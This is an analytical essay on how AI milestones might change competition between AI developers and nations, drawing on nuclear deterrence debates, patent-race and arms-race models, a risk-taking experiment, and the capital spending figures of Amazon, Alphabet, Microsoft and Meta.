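In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist James Fearon disputes the last step of the argument. He doubts that any AI could give its owner a safe way to attack a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. To disarm such a country, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and a single failure could lead to the destruction of one of the attacker's cities.

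The defender could also respond cheaply by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or choosing its moves by something like a coin toss, which no intelligence can predict without the relevant physical information. If missile defence became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country or hide them on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

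Fearon also doubts that economic growth would decide the contest. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. If he is right, a country could fall far behind in AI and income and still refuse to surrender. It would also have reason to improve its nuclear forces in response to the leader's progress, so the milestone would start another round of an arms race.

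Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that people who speculate about what superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon had anticipated something like this, and argued that if we allow AI any power that the laws of physics permit, we can imagine endless threats with no defence against them, and planning becomes impossible.

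Fearon makes the stronger case about existing forces, since a disarming attack would have to work almost perfectly the first time. He is less convincing about countermeasures that do not yet exist. Decoys and new weapons take years to build, and he accepts that an AI breakthrough could weaken a country's deterrent until it adapts. A fast intelligence explosion would leave little time to adapt. His argument also applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons, not to other countries or to a company whose competitor has pulled far ahead.

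Fear of a decisive advantage could cause a war even if no such advantage was coming. In the same Perry World House and RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that a government may attack because it expects its rival to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike, whether or not the technology would work. Bauschard applies this argument to the large American lead that some people see as a safety margin. Chinese leaders might think they were running out of time to act, and move against Taiwan or American AI companies.

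Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that governments would go this far. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act, and neither nuclear power is likely to risk annihilation over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and visible signs of an intelligence explosion could make a government equally desperate. Rendall and colleagues also point out that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes either that China would let the United States reach superintelligence first and then accept American terms, or that the United States could disarm China with tolerable losses.

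Sabotage carries less risk of a full war, because a victim may not be able to prove who did it. But it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme, and a country whose data centres were bombed could rebuild them in better-protected places.

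## What leaders and followers gain by carrying on

The four views disagree partly about what is left to win after a milestone. Both sides can stop if nothing is left, but they lose something by stopping if profits or safety still depend on who is ahead. Economists have modelled these situations since the 1970s, usually with patents in mind. In most of their models, the gap between the rivals matters as well as the size of the reward.

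### Races for a single prize

In a patent race, the first company to make a discovery gets the patent and the others get nothing. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two companies that must complete the same number of steps. In each period, a company can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It sees what its rival did only after the period ends.

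Suppose the prize is worth 100, and in each period a company can take one step for 5 or two steps for 12. If two companies are level with four steps to go, both take two steps per period. Each spends 24 in total and has an even chance of the prize, so its expected profit is 50 − 24 = 26. But if one company has four steps left and the other has six or more, the follower gives up. The leader then takes one step per period and makes a profit of 100 − 20 = 80.

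A follower only one step behind has a harder choice, because it could catch up by moving quickly. With these numbers, if the leader has three steps left and the follower has four, the follower gives up about 96% of the time. The leader still takes two steps about two-thirds of the time, in case the follower tries to catch up.

In this model, effort can fall long before anyone wins. If an early milestone opens a wide enough gap, the follower quits (the discouragement effect), and the leader then slows down because it no longer has a rival.

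Even a tiny gap can make the follower quit if it has no way to overtake. Both companies know that the leader will eventually be far enough along to profit from continuing, whatever the follower does. The follower would then have to quit, so it saves money by quitting at once. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this can happen even when the follower is almost as likely as the leader to make the discovery first.

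Other models give the rival less influence over the leader. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only contestant. In that case the leader wouldn't slow down when its rival withdrew, because the rival hadn't been affecting its pace.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) added luck to a model of competition as a race. In this model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985) had found a similar pattern in a two-stage race, where both companies work harder if the follower draws level. Competition should therefore intensify when a follower matches the leader's milestone.

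People behave roughly this way in the laboratory. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had pairs of anonymous players invest in a simulated patent race and gave some players a head start. On average, players who were level made the most effort, leaders made less, and followers made the least.

In these models, effort stops once someone wins the prize because the modellers assume there is nothing else to win. The models can explain why a race slows down before the finish, but they can't show whether a real contest has a finish.

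### How a follower gets back in

A follower has more reason to continue if it can leapfrog the leader rather than just narrow the gap. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. If the work has stages, a lucky breakthrough in the first stage may put the follower in front. The follower may also make progress in secret, before the leader can respond. As the delay in seeing a rival's work shrinks towards zero, even a follower that is only slightly behind drops out.

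AI developers usually see their rivals' released models but not the ones those rivals are still testing. This secrecy should keep more developers competing, because a company that looks beaten may be preparing something better.

A follower can also try a different approach. In *Two Ways to the Top*, companies can choose between ordinary research and a "crazy" technology, and a follower takes the lead with a single success at either. The follower chooses the crazy technology when it is far behind. If this technology becomes cheaper, followers try harder when the gap is large, but effort falls when the gap is small, because falling behind is less harmful and pulling ahead is less profitable.

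A milestone can also persuade everyone that the prize is larger than they thought. Fudenberg and colleagues find that a larger prize makes close rivals compete for longer but doesn't affect a follower two or more steps behind. So if a new model convinced investors that AGI would be worth ten times as much, companies near the frontier should spend more, while those far behind might still drop out. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so several developers seem close enough to keep trying.

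### Contests that continue after each success

Many companies compete for customers year after year, with no final patent to win. Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, models two companies that innovate repeatedly and finds that competition is not always fiercest when they are level. A company invests when it is far enough ahead to make its lead last, and also when it is behind and wants to avoid falling further back. A leader that has just passed a milestone may therefore try harder, hoping to get so far ahead that its rival can't catch up.

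How hard a leader works depends partly on whether it keeps what it learns. *Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (Steinmetz, 2008) presents a model in which a leader's effort grows with its lead if each project starts from scratch, because the leader wants to avoid future competition. If research gives companies lasting knowledge, leaders in the model ease off. AI developers carry knowledge from one AI model to the next, which is some reason to think a leader could relax, although researchers who change jobs take much of that knowledge to rivals.

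*The Task Frontier Race* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI and separates two gains from a better model. One comes from work that no model could do before, and the other from customers who leave a rival. Suppose AI already does work worth 100, shared equally by two companies. One of them releases a model that adds 1 to the total and raises its market share to 60%. Its revenue goes from 50 to 60.6. Only 0.6 of the increase comes from the new work, and the other 10 from its rival.

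If the model cost 8 to build, the company was right to build it, even though the technical gain was almost worthless. The rival has the same incentive to win the customers back. So developers could keep spending heavily after technical progress has nearly stopped, if customers switch easily and the existing market is large. Competitive drive falls only when the value of new work, the value of a rival's customers and the benefit to future projects are all small compared with the cost.

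The paper is theoretical and has no data on actual AI companies, but its central point about market share is hard to dispute for any industry with large sales and customers who readily switch companies. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also treats AI profits as a continuing flow that rises with a company's own capability and falls with its rival's, but it adds a shared risk of disaster that can make both companies slow down.

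### Richardson's arms race

Countries that fear each other also have no final prize. Lewis Fry Richardson's equations describe how quickly each of two countries adds to its arms, where *x* is one country's level of arms and *y* is the other's:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here *k* is how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, *a* is how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back, and *g* is hostility, which would make it arm even if its rival had no weapons. These values could differ between the two countries, but using the same ones makes the arithmetic easier.

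With *a* = 2, *k* = 1 and *g* = 10, both countries settle at 10, because 10 − 20 + 10 = 0 and neither has a reason to change. The table shows where they settle if something changes.

| What changes | Country x | Country y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Both react more strongly (*k* rises to 1.5) | 20 | 20 |
| Only country x reacts more strongly | 14 | 12 |
| Country y gives up all its arms | 5 | 0 |
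| Hostility ends on both sides (*g* falls to 0) | 0 | 0 |

A milestone that makes both countries 50% more reactive doubles their arms. A milestone that alarms only country x still leads country y to build more. If *k* reaches *a*, both countries' arms keep growing until something outside the equations stops them.

High reactivity also makes a race slower to end. If hostility disappears and the equations measure time in years, both countries' arms halve in about eight months when *k* is 1, but in about seventeen months when *k* is 1.5, because each side reacts more strongly to the arms the other still has.

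The equations have no term for reaching a goal. A new weapon changes the outcome only if it makes countries more reactive, more hostile or more burdened by cost. This fits the nuclear record in one important respect. The largest cuts came when hostility between Washington and Moscow fell, and no technical success explains them.

The countries in Richardson's model are simpler than real ones, however. They do not plan ahead, and they know exactly what weapons their rival has. During the missile gap, Americans reacted to Soviet missiles that did not exist. The American stockpile also shrank after 1967 while the Soviet one grew, and the equations fit this only if someone adjusts *a*, *k* or *g* afterwards, which would let them fit almost any history.

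### Leaders with profits to protect

A new product can replace some of the profits that a market leader already earns. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist therefore gains less from a new product than an outsider would, which is known as the replacement effect.

Suppose a leader earns 10 a year and would earn 14 with a new product. If nobody threatens its position, it gains 4 by innovating. An outsider that now earns nothing and could earn 7 from the same product has more reason to develop it.

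Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that the leader must also consider what happens if the outsider innovates first. If the leader would earn 14 by innovating first but only 2 if the outsider did, innovating is worth 12 to the leader, compared with 7 to the outsider. The leader can afford to outspend the outsider because it would earn 14 by keeping the market to itself, while two competing companies would earn only 2 + 7 = 9 between them.

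Most leaders are between these cases. In this example, if the leader thinks its rival has a 50% chance of succeeding, doing nothing would bring an average of 6, so innovating would add 8. Suppose the new product costs 7 to develop. The leader should then develop it only if it thinks the rival's chance of succeeding is above 37.5%.

A milestone can raise or lower that estimate. It may show rivals that the product is possible, making them a greater threat to the leader, or it may put the leader so far ahead that it can rely on its existing product. If a rival then drops out, the value of innovating falls from as much as 12 to 4, and the leader stops, even though it could still build something better. The rival's withdrawal would be the immediate cause, but the milestone might have led to that withdrawal.

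Gilbert and Newbery assumed that a leader could secure the discovery by spending enough. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that when discovery is uncertain, a leader may try less hard than its challenger, because success would also end its existing profits sooner. AI research is uncertain, but top AI models have lately kept first place for a median of about seven weeks, so few leading developers can expect their current profits to go unchallenged. At present, the threat from rivals probably matters more to them than the replacement effect.

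### More competition can mean less innovation

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion and four co-authors, 2005) brings several of these incentives together. Using data on British companies from 1973 to 1994, it found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. More competition encourages companies that are level to innovate so they can pull ahead of one another, but it discourages followers, who expect to earn less from catching up.

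A milestone that draws new companies into a market could then raise or lower effort, depending on where the market already was on the curve. But the curve may not have the same shape everywhere. Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis with American data in 2013 and found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased.

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, studied Intel and AMD, which made nearly all the processors in personal computers. They estimated how customers choose when to upgrade and how the companies set prices and research spending, then used the estimates to simulate a market without AMD, the smaller company. In the simulation, processor quality improved 4.2% faster, but higher prices cost consumers $12 billion a year.

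Intel would have innovated more without AMD, partly because its processors last for years. A customer with a working computer does not need another one, so Intel has to compete with the chips it has already sold. Without AMD, it could also charge more for each improvement, which would make research more profitable. In a December 2011 draft of the study, keeping AMD out of half the market left consumers better off because the benefits of faster innovation compound.

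These results come from a simulation, since AMD never left the market. However, an earlier 2010 version of the study reports that competition raises innovation if customers care a lot about quality and little about price.

Intel's main reason to keep innovating without a rival, the need to sell upgrades, is weaker in AI. Customers usually rent AI models by the month or pay for each use, so a developer with no rivals would keep earning money without selling upgrades. Competition also raises innovation when customers care about quality, and programmers who pay high prices for the best model resemble those customers. The study is good evidence that a leader may keep innovating after its rival is gone, but an AI monopoly would have less need to do so than Intel.

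### The genome race

A milestone in the race to read the human genome, the complete set of human DNA, affected the two contestants differently. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and expected to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a private company, later named Celera, that would read the genome in three years and sell access to its data. In response, the public project set earlier deadlines: spring 2000 for a rough draft and 2003 for a finished version.

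On 26 June 2000 the Human Genome Project and Celera announced their drafts together at the White House. Celera then retreated from sequencing. Venter left in January 2002 as the company turned to developing drugs, and in 2005 it stopped selling its genome database and made the data public. The Human Genome Project continued until April 2003, when it declared the sequence finished. The sequence still had gaps that the project's methods could not read, and another group of scientists filled nearly all of them in 2022.

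The public scientists kept working after the draft genome because they wanted a complete sequence and had funding to produce one. Celera left mainly because the prize had turned out to be worth little. It wanted subscribers, but it was competing with scientists who put their data online for free, usually within a day. Its share price had plunged in March 2000, three months before the milestone, when President Clinton and the British prime minister Tony Blair called for free access to raw genome data. Biotechnology shares were also falling from a speculative peak, which made money harder to raise.

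Free open-weight models could undercut AI companies that sell access to closed models, as the free public genome undercut Celera. But a genome needs to be read only once, and the public version was as useful as Celera's for most purposes. AI models go out of date, so a company can still charge for access to a model that is a few months ahead of the free ones.

### Safe and unsafe choices in an experimental race

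Competitive drive shows in willingness to take risks as well as in spending. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) examined this willingness in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company in a race against another participant, and both chose between safe and unsafe development in every round.

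A safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice one and a half. If both players chose safe, they earned 1 point each for the round, and if both chose unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

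Unsafe choices also raised the risk of losing everything, but only for a winner or players who tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who chose unsafe development half the time had a 30% chance of ending with nothing.

In the riskier groups, players would score more if both were always safe than if both were always unsafe. Over a nine-round race, two always-safe players would each finish with 59 points, while two always-unsafe players would average about 27 points in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. But a player in the 60% group could score even more by making a single unsafe choice against an always-safe rival. That player would win the whole prize and average about 103 points, because one fast round was enough to finish ahead.

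Participants chose unsafe development 58% of the time in the main analysis, which covers 338 people and leaves out the first round. The average was 64% in the lowest-risk group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% risk groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people facing a 90% risk would be more careful than those facing 60%, but they were not. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

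The clearest pattern was that participants copied their rivals. In one of the main statistical models, a participant's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just chosen it. The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence about that is weaker. When both players had just been safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to take a risk, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed models. When a player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimates were in the opposite direction, with players further ahead more likely to take a risk.

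Both findings came from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing the data, as they acknowledge, and neither establishes cause and effect. The stakes were also tiny, and the losses fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas a serious AI accident could harm millions of other people. Every participant had a rival and nobody played on after winning, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without a rival or after a win.

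If people in AI companies copy each other's risk-taking as these players did, a leader that becomes more careful after a milestone might make its rivals more careful too, but a leader that keeps cutting corners will probably keep others doing the same.

### Three technologies, several kinds of reward

No single model of competition fits AI, because developers and the governments behind them want different things from it. A company selling coding tools competes continually for customers, while an intelligence agency may need to stay ahead of a particular opponent. Someone who expects automated research to give its owner permanent dominance is racing for a single prize, whether or not that prize exists. The same AI milestone could therefore lead some competitors to relax and others to speed up.

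| Contest | What remained, or would remain, after the milestone | Closest model | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Moon landing | Little that the American public or its leaders would pay for | Single prize | Well for the lack of a successor to Apollo; less well for the timing, since NASA's budget was already falling years before the landing |
| Nuclear weapons | Security that depended on the rival's forces | Richardson's arms race | Well for the early build-up and the cuts of the 1990s; poorly for the American decline after 1967 |
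| AI sold to customers | Profits that depend on staying competitive | Continuing race for market share | Well so far, because leads are short and customers can switch |
| AI for cyberattack, defence and espionage | Security that depends on the rival's systems | Richardson's arms race | Plausibly, but secrecy hides most of the evidence |
| AI that could give its owner a decisive advantage | Nothing for the loser to compete for | Single prize | Unknown, because nobody has reached such a milestone |

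## What AI developers spent after past milestones

A company that wants one public victory can stop once it has won, as IBM and Google's DeepMind did when each ended a famous game-playing project soon after it succeeded. Since 2022 the main milestones have been products, and a company that sells AI models has to worry about its rivals' next release. The largest companies now spend almost three times as much on data centres and other lasting assets as they did in 2024.

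### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

In 1989 IBM hired Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, who had worked on a chess computer as students at Carnegie Mellon University. Deep Blue, the machine they developed at IBM, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. Kasparov wanted a rematch, but IBM turned him down, retired the computer and later gave parts of it to museums.

IBM had little to gain from another match. It sold computers rather than chess programs, and a later defeat would have spoiled the good advertising from its victory. Hsu left in 1999, while Campbell stayed in the research division. That December IBM announced a $100 million project to build Blue Gene, a supercomputer for studying proteins. Its next AI contest of similar fame was in 2011, when its Watson system won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM did not publish what it spent on AI in between, so its overall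 effort may have fallen or just become less visible. Other programmers kept working on chess, and in 2006 a program called Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on an ordinary PC.

DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, stopped even sooner. On 27 May 2017 its program AlphaGo completed a 3–0 win over Ke Jie, the top-ranked player of the board game Go, and DeepMind announced the same day that AlphaGo would play no more competitive matches. That October its researchers published a version that learned without studying human games, and they then moved on to programs for chess and the video game StarCraft II. DeepMind also expanded its work on predicting the shapes of proteins, for which its head, Demis Hassabis, shared a Nobel Prize in 2024.

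DeepMind's British accounts show that its staff costs rose from about £200 million in 2017 to almost £400 million in 2018. AlphaGo stopped playing matches over the same period, so its matches alone are a poor measure of the company's drive. DeepMind had always treated Go as a test on the way to general AI, so winning did not change its main goal.

### Product releases since 2022

The next milestones gave companies something to sell. The table shows what the company that reached each one did next, and what its rivals did.

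| Milestone | The company's next moves | Rivals' next moves |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | OpenAI took a large new investment from Microsoft in January 2023 and released GPT-4 in March | Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 and merged its two main AI laboratories in April |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI released a cheaper version, GPT-4 Turbo, in November | Anthropic released its first Claude model the same day, Meta released Llama 2 in July, and Google released Gemini in December |
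| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May | OpenAI released o3-mini within two weeks; Meta, Alphabet and Amazon announced much higher capital spending within three |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December | Google released Gemini 3 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, both in November |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI planned an October update but shelved it over safety problems | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |

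Reuters reported both the shelved update and the launch of Opus 5.5, which came 19 days after Astra. Anthropic must have been working on Opus 5.5 well before Astra came out, since a model takes months to train and test. OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT. The dates therefore show that nobody stopped, but they are little evidence of whether one release caused the next.

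The closest example of a leader slowing down came after GPT-4. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, and GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. OpenAI had a large lead when Altman spoke, and in economic models of races, a leader in that position often slows down. But OpenAI also needed far more chips for its next big model, and Altman said it was working on improvements to GPT-4.

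OpenAI behaved differently once its rivals caught up. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to prioritize improving ChatGPT over other projects. This fits the prediction that leaders work harder when the gap closes.

DeepSeek's R1 is a less obvious case. DeepSeek reported low training costs, and on 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI companies would need fewer chips. AI companies then announced that they would buy more, but some of this spending was already planned. Microsoft had said at the start of January, before R1's release, that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the financial year then under way.

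### Harder tests

Researchers have retired solved tests, as IBM retired Deep Blue, and moved on to harder ones. In 2019, the computer scientist François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Models did badly on it for five years, until OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024. A second version followed in March 2025 and a third in March 2026. The best frontier model scored 0.5% on the third version at its release, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software.

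Models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult original problems, when it appeared in November 2024. Epoch added a harder level, Tier 4, in July 2025, and the best model scored about 5% on it. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of the Tier 4 problems and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. OpenAI has since turned to research mathematics, which has no answer key.

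New tests are weak evidence of competitive drive, because outside researchers write most of them and deliberately choose tasks that current models fail. A better sign is that developers keep putting money and computing time into the new tests after beating the old ones.

### Spending by the four largest companies

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta account for most of the industry's capital expenditure, which is spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Together they spent about $250 billion in 2024 and, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware, about $410 billion in 2025, an increase of 64%. In October 2026 they forecast a combined $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, 76 to 80% more than in 2025.

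Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. Fitzgerald counts finance leases, which are long rentals that work like purchases, so his figure for Amazon is slightly higher than the $77.3 billion the company reports.

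Amazon's filings show how the increase has affected its free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after it pays for property and equipment. Amazon (2024) reported free cash flow of $47.7 billion over the twelve months to September 2024. The later figures in the table come from Amazon (2025), Amazon (2026) and, for September 2026, IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026). Spending on property and equipment is operating cash flow minus free cash flow.

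| Twelve months to | Cash from operations, $ billion | Spending on property and equipment, $ billion | Free cash flow, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 112.7 | 65.0 | 47.7 |
| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | −7.6 |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

Amazon's spending more than tripled in two years, while cash from its operations rose by half. Not all of this spending goes to AI. D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that the $220 billion forecast for 2026 also covers robots and satellites.

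Capital expenditure is an indirect measure of the race to build better models. Alphabet and Meta train their own leading models, but Amazon and Microsoft build many of their data centres to rent to customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Capital expenditure also doesn't distinguish data centres used to answer customers' questions from those used to train the next frontier model.

### The outlook for 2027 and 2028

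All four companies expect to spend more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably reach a trillion dollars between them unless the industry deliberately slows AI development. Other forecasts cover different groups of companies. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, counts the four plus Oracle and the data-centre company CoreWeave, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. TrendForce, a market research firm, leaves out CoreWeave and adds ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Two banks estimate total spending instead. UBS forecasts AI investment worldwide, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Projects AI Investment Surge to 1.4 Trillion Dollars by Year 2027*, and JPMorgan looks at total AI capital spending, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026).

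| Forecaster | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | about $800 billion | over $1 trillion | no figure |
| TrendForce | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | no figure |
| UBS | $1 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| JPMorgan | a little over half the 2027 figure | $1.4 trillion | about the same as 2027 |

UBS expects spending to grow 40% in 2027 and only 7% in 2028, and JPMorgan expects it to level off in 2028. Neither forecast depends on anyone reaching AGI or any other milestone. If spending flattens in 2028 after someone announces a breakthrough, people may attribute the slowdown to the breakthrough, even though banks had predicted it in 2026.

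Some of the increase also comes from higher equipment prices. TrendForce raised its 2027 forecast partly because components cost more, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Companies' spending will therefore grow faster than the number of chips they install.

### Signs of strain

Like Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are spending more cash than they bring in. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, its second negative quarter in a row. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion that quarter and raised another $12.4 billion by selling shares. Meta's free cash flow was negative $2.12 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026), which also describes a company filing about a possible need to raise hundreds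 of billions of dollars over several years. According to AktienCheck's *Meta-Aktie* (2026), Meta plans to create a new class of nonvoting shares, which would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

Microsoft still had cash left over, which kept the four companies' combined free cash flow positive for the twelve months to September 2026. Fitzgerald put the total at $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

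Shareholders reacted badly to some of these results. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in one day, the worst in its history, erasing about $500 billion of its value. Amazon's fell about 7% after it reported. But Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, points out that Alphabet's profits had missed expectations and its search business was slowing, while Amazon's advertising sales had disappointed. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after its results, although it was spending heavily too. Investors seem to have objected to weak results elsewhere in these businesses as well as to the cost of AI.

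Microsoft was the only one of the four to lower its spending forecast for 2026, from $175 billion to $170 billion. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said other companies had delivered computing capacity late and "we still have demand that exceeds supply". The cut is evidence of a shortage, not of reduced effort by Microsoft.

### How lenders and investors could end the growth

A company can ignore doubters for a long time while it pays for data centres with its own cash, but once it borrows, it needs lenders to share its optimism. Moody's estimates that the six companies it follows will spend about $800 billion in 2026, more than the $644 billion in cash they generated, after dividends, in the year to June. It expects most of them to manage the extra debt, but warns that higher borrowing costs could eventually slow their spending.

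Higher interest rates can make a project not worth building even if the technology and the company's rivals haven't changed. Alphabet puts about 65% of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, which usually last six years, and 35% into data centres, which last seven to 40. Suppose a company borrows $50 billion for a project with the same mix, and its buildings last 20 years. The equipment and buildings lose about $6.3 billion of value a year. At 5% interest, the company pays another $2.5 billion, so the project has to earn $8.8 billion a year after running costs to break even. At 8%, it has to earn $10.3 billion, so a project that would earn $9.5 billion is no longer worth building.

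In October 2022, Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in one day after it forecast higher spending, much of it on virtual reality and AI. Two weeks later it announced 11,000 job cuts, and its capital expenditure fell from about $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023. Meta had not reached a goal or lost a race before making these cuts, and shareholders could not have forced them because Zuckerberg controlled most of the votes.

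The biggest companies would probably be the last to run short of money. The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all have high credit ratings and account for 85% of the spending that Moody's projects for 2027. Smaller cloud companies and AI developers depend more on outside funding, so a loss of confidence would hurt them first.

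A fall in the value of AI developers could still hurt the large companies that own stakes in them. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon's pre-tax income included $53.4 billion of gains from outside its operations, mostly on its investment in Anthropic. Those gains brought in no cash to pay for data centres, and a fall in Anthropic's value would turn them into losses. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its investments in the third quarter.

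UBS says it would worry about a turning point if data-centre capacity grew faster than demand, AI laboratories' revenue growth slowed sharply, or customers used less of the cloud capacity available. A milestone could affect any of these, for instance if a new model needed much less computing power, but so could a recession or disappointing sales.

### Other explanations for the spending

The timing of the spending gives only limited support to the idea that milestones make AI companies try harder. Combined capital expenditure at the four companies was roughly $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, so it hardly changed in the year after ChatGPT's release, and the steep rise began only in 2024. Microsoft was spending more in 2023, but Amazon was cutting back after building too many warehouses during the pandemic, and Meta was cutting costs.

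Fitzgerald collected the companies' forecasts before and after the release of Astra, a more recent milestone. In July 2026 they planned to spend between $720 billion and $745 billion that year, and in October between $720 billion and $740 billion. Meta had raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft had made its $5 billion cut. Alphabet said in October that it continued to expect a significant increase in 2027, so that plan was not a response to Astra either.

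Companies can't change their spending plans quickly. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Moody's found that the five largest companies it follows had commitments of $2.8 trillion in the middle of 2026, including $1 trillion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun. Moody's excludes most of this sum from its measure of their debt. Suppliers of memory chips for AI have sold almost all their output for 2027 and 2028. Even if every executive had concluded from Astra that the race was over, spending in 2027 might look much the same, though some companies might try to sell or sublet capacity.

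Customers also give companies a reason to build. In the third quarter, revenue rose 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. Moody's analyst Sean Hwang told The Korea Times that the companies would have invested even more in 2026 if chipmakers could have supplied enough memory. A monopolist with that many customers waiting would build data centres too, so spending can grow even if rivalry does not.

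But competition and customer demand are hard to separate, since a company that can't serve its customers may lose them to a competitor. Hwang thought these companies risked more by investing too little than by investing too much. People reason this way in a race, but also in any fast-growing market.

There is no comparison group that could show how milestones affected spending. Researchers can't observe an AI industry in which nobody released ChatGPT or R1, and the few companies involved all react to the same news. The record does rule out that success made these companies cut their total spending soon afterward. Milestones may have raised spending, made no difference, or even slightly reduced it while demand increased it by more.

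### Promises tied to AGI

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

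The pledge applies only before the milestone and only if OpenAI is behind, so it does not commit OpenAI to slow down if it gets there first, or to do anything about a rival it considers careless. The Charter also names no outside judge of whether a rival is safe enough or close enough to the milestone. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the pledge for any competitor, and it has kept releasing models that compete with Anthropic's and Google's. The pledge would now be much harder to honour, because investors have paid for a share of OpenAI's future profits and would lose a great deal if OpenAI started helping a rival.

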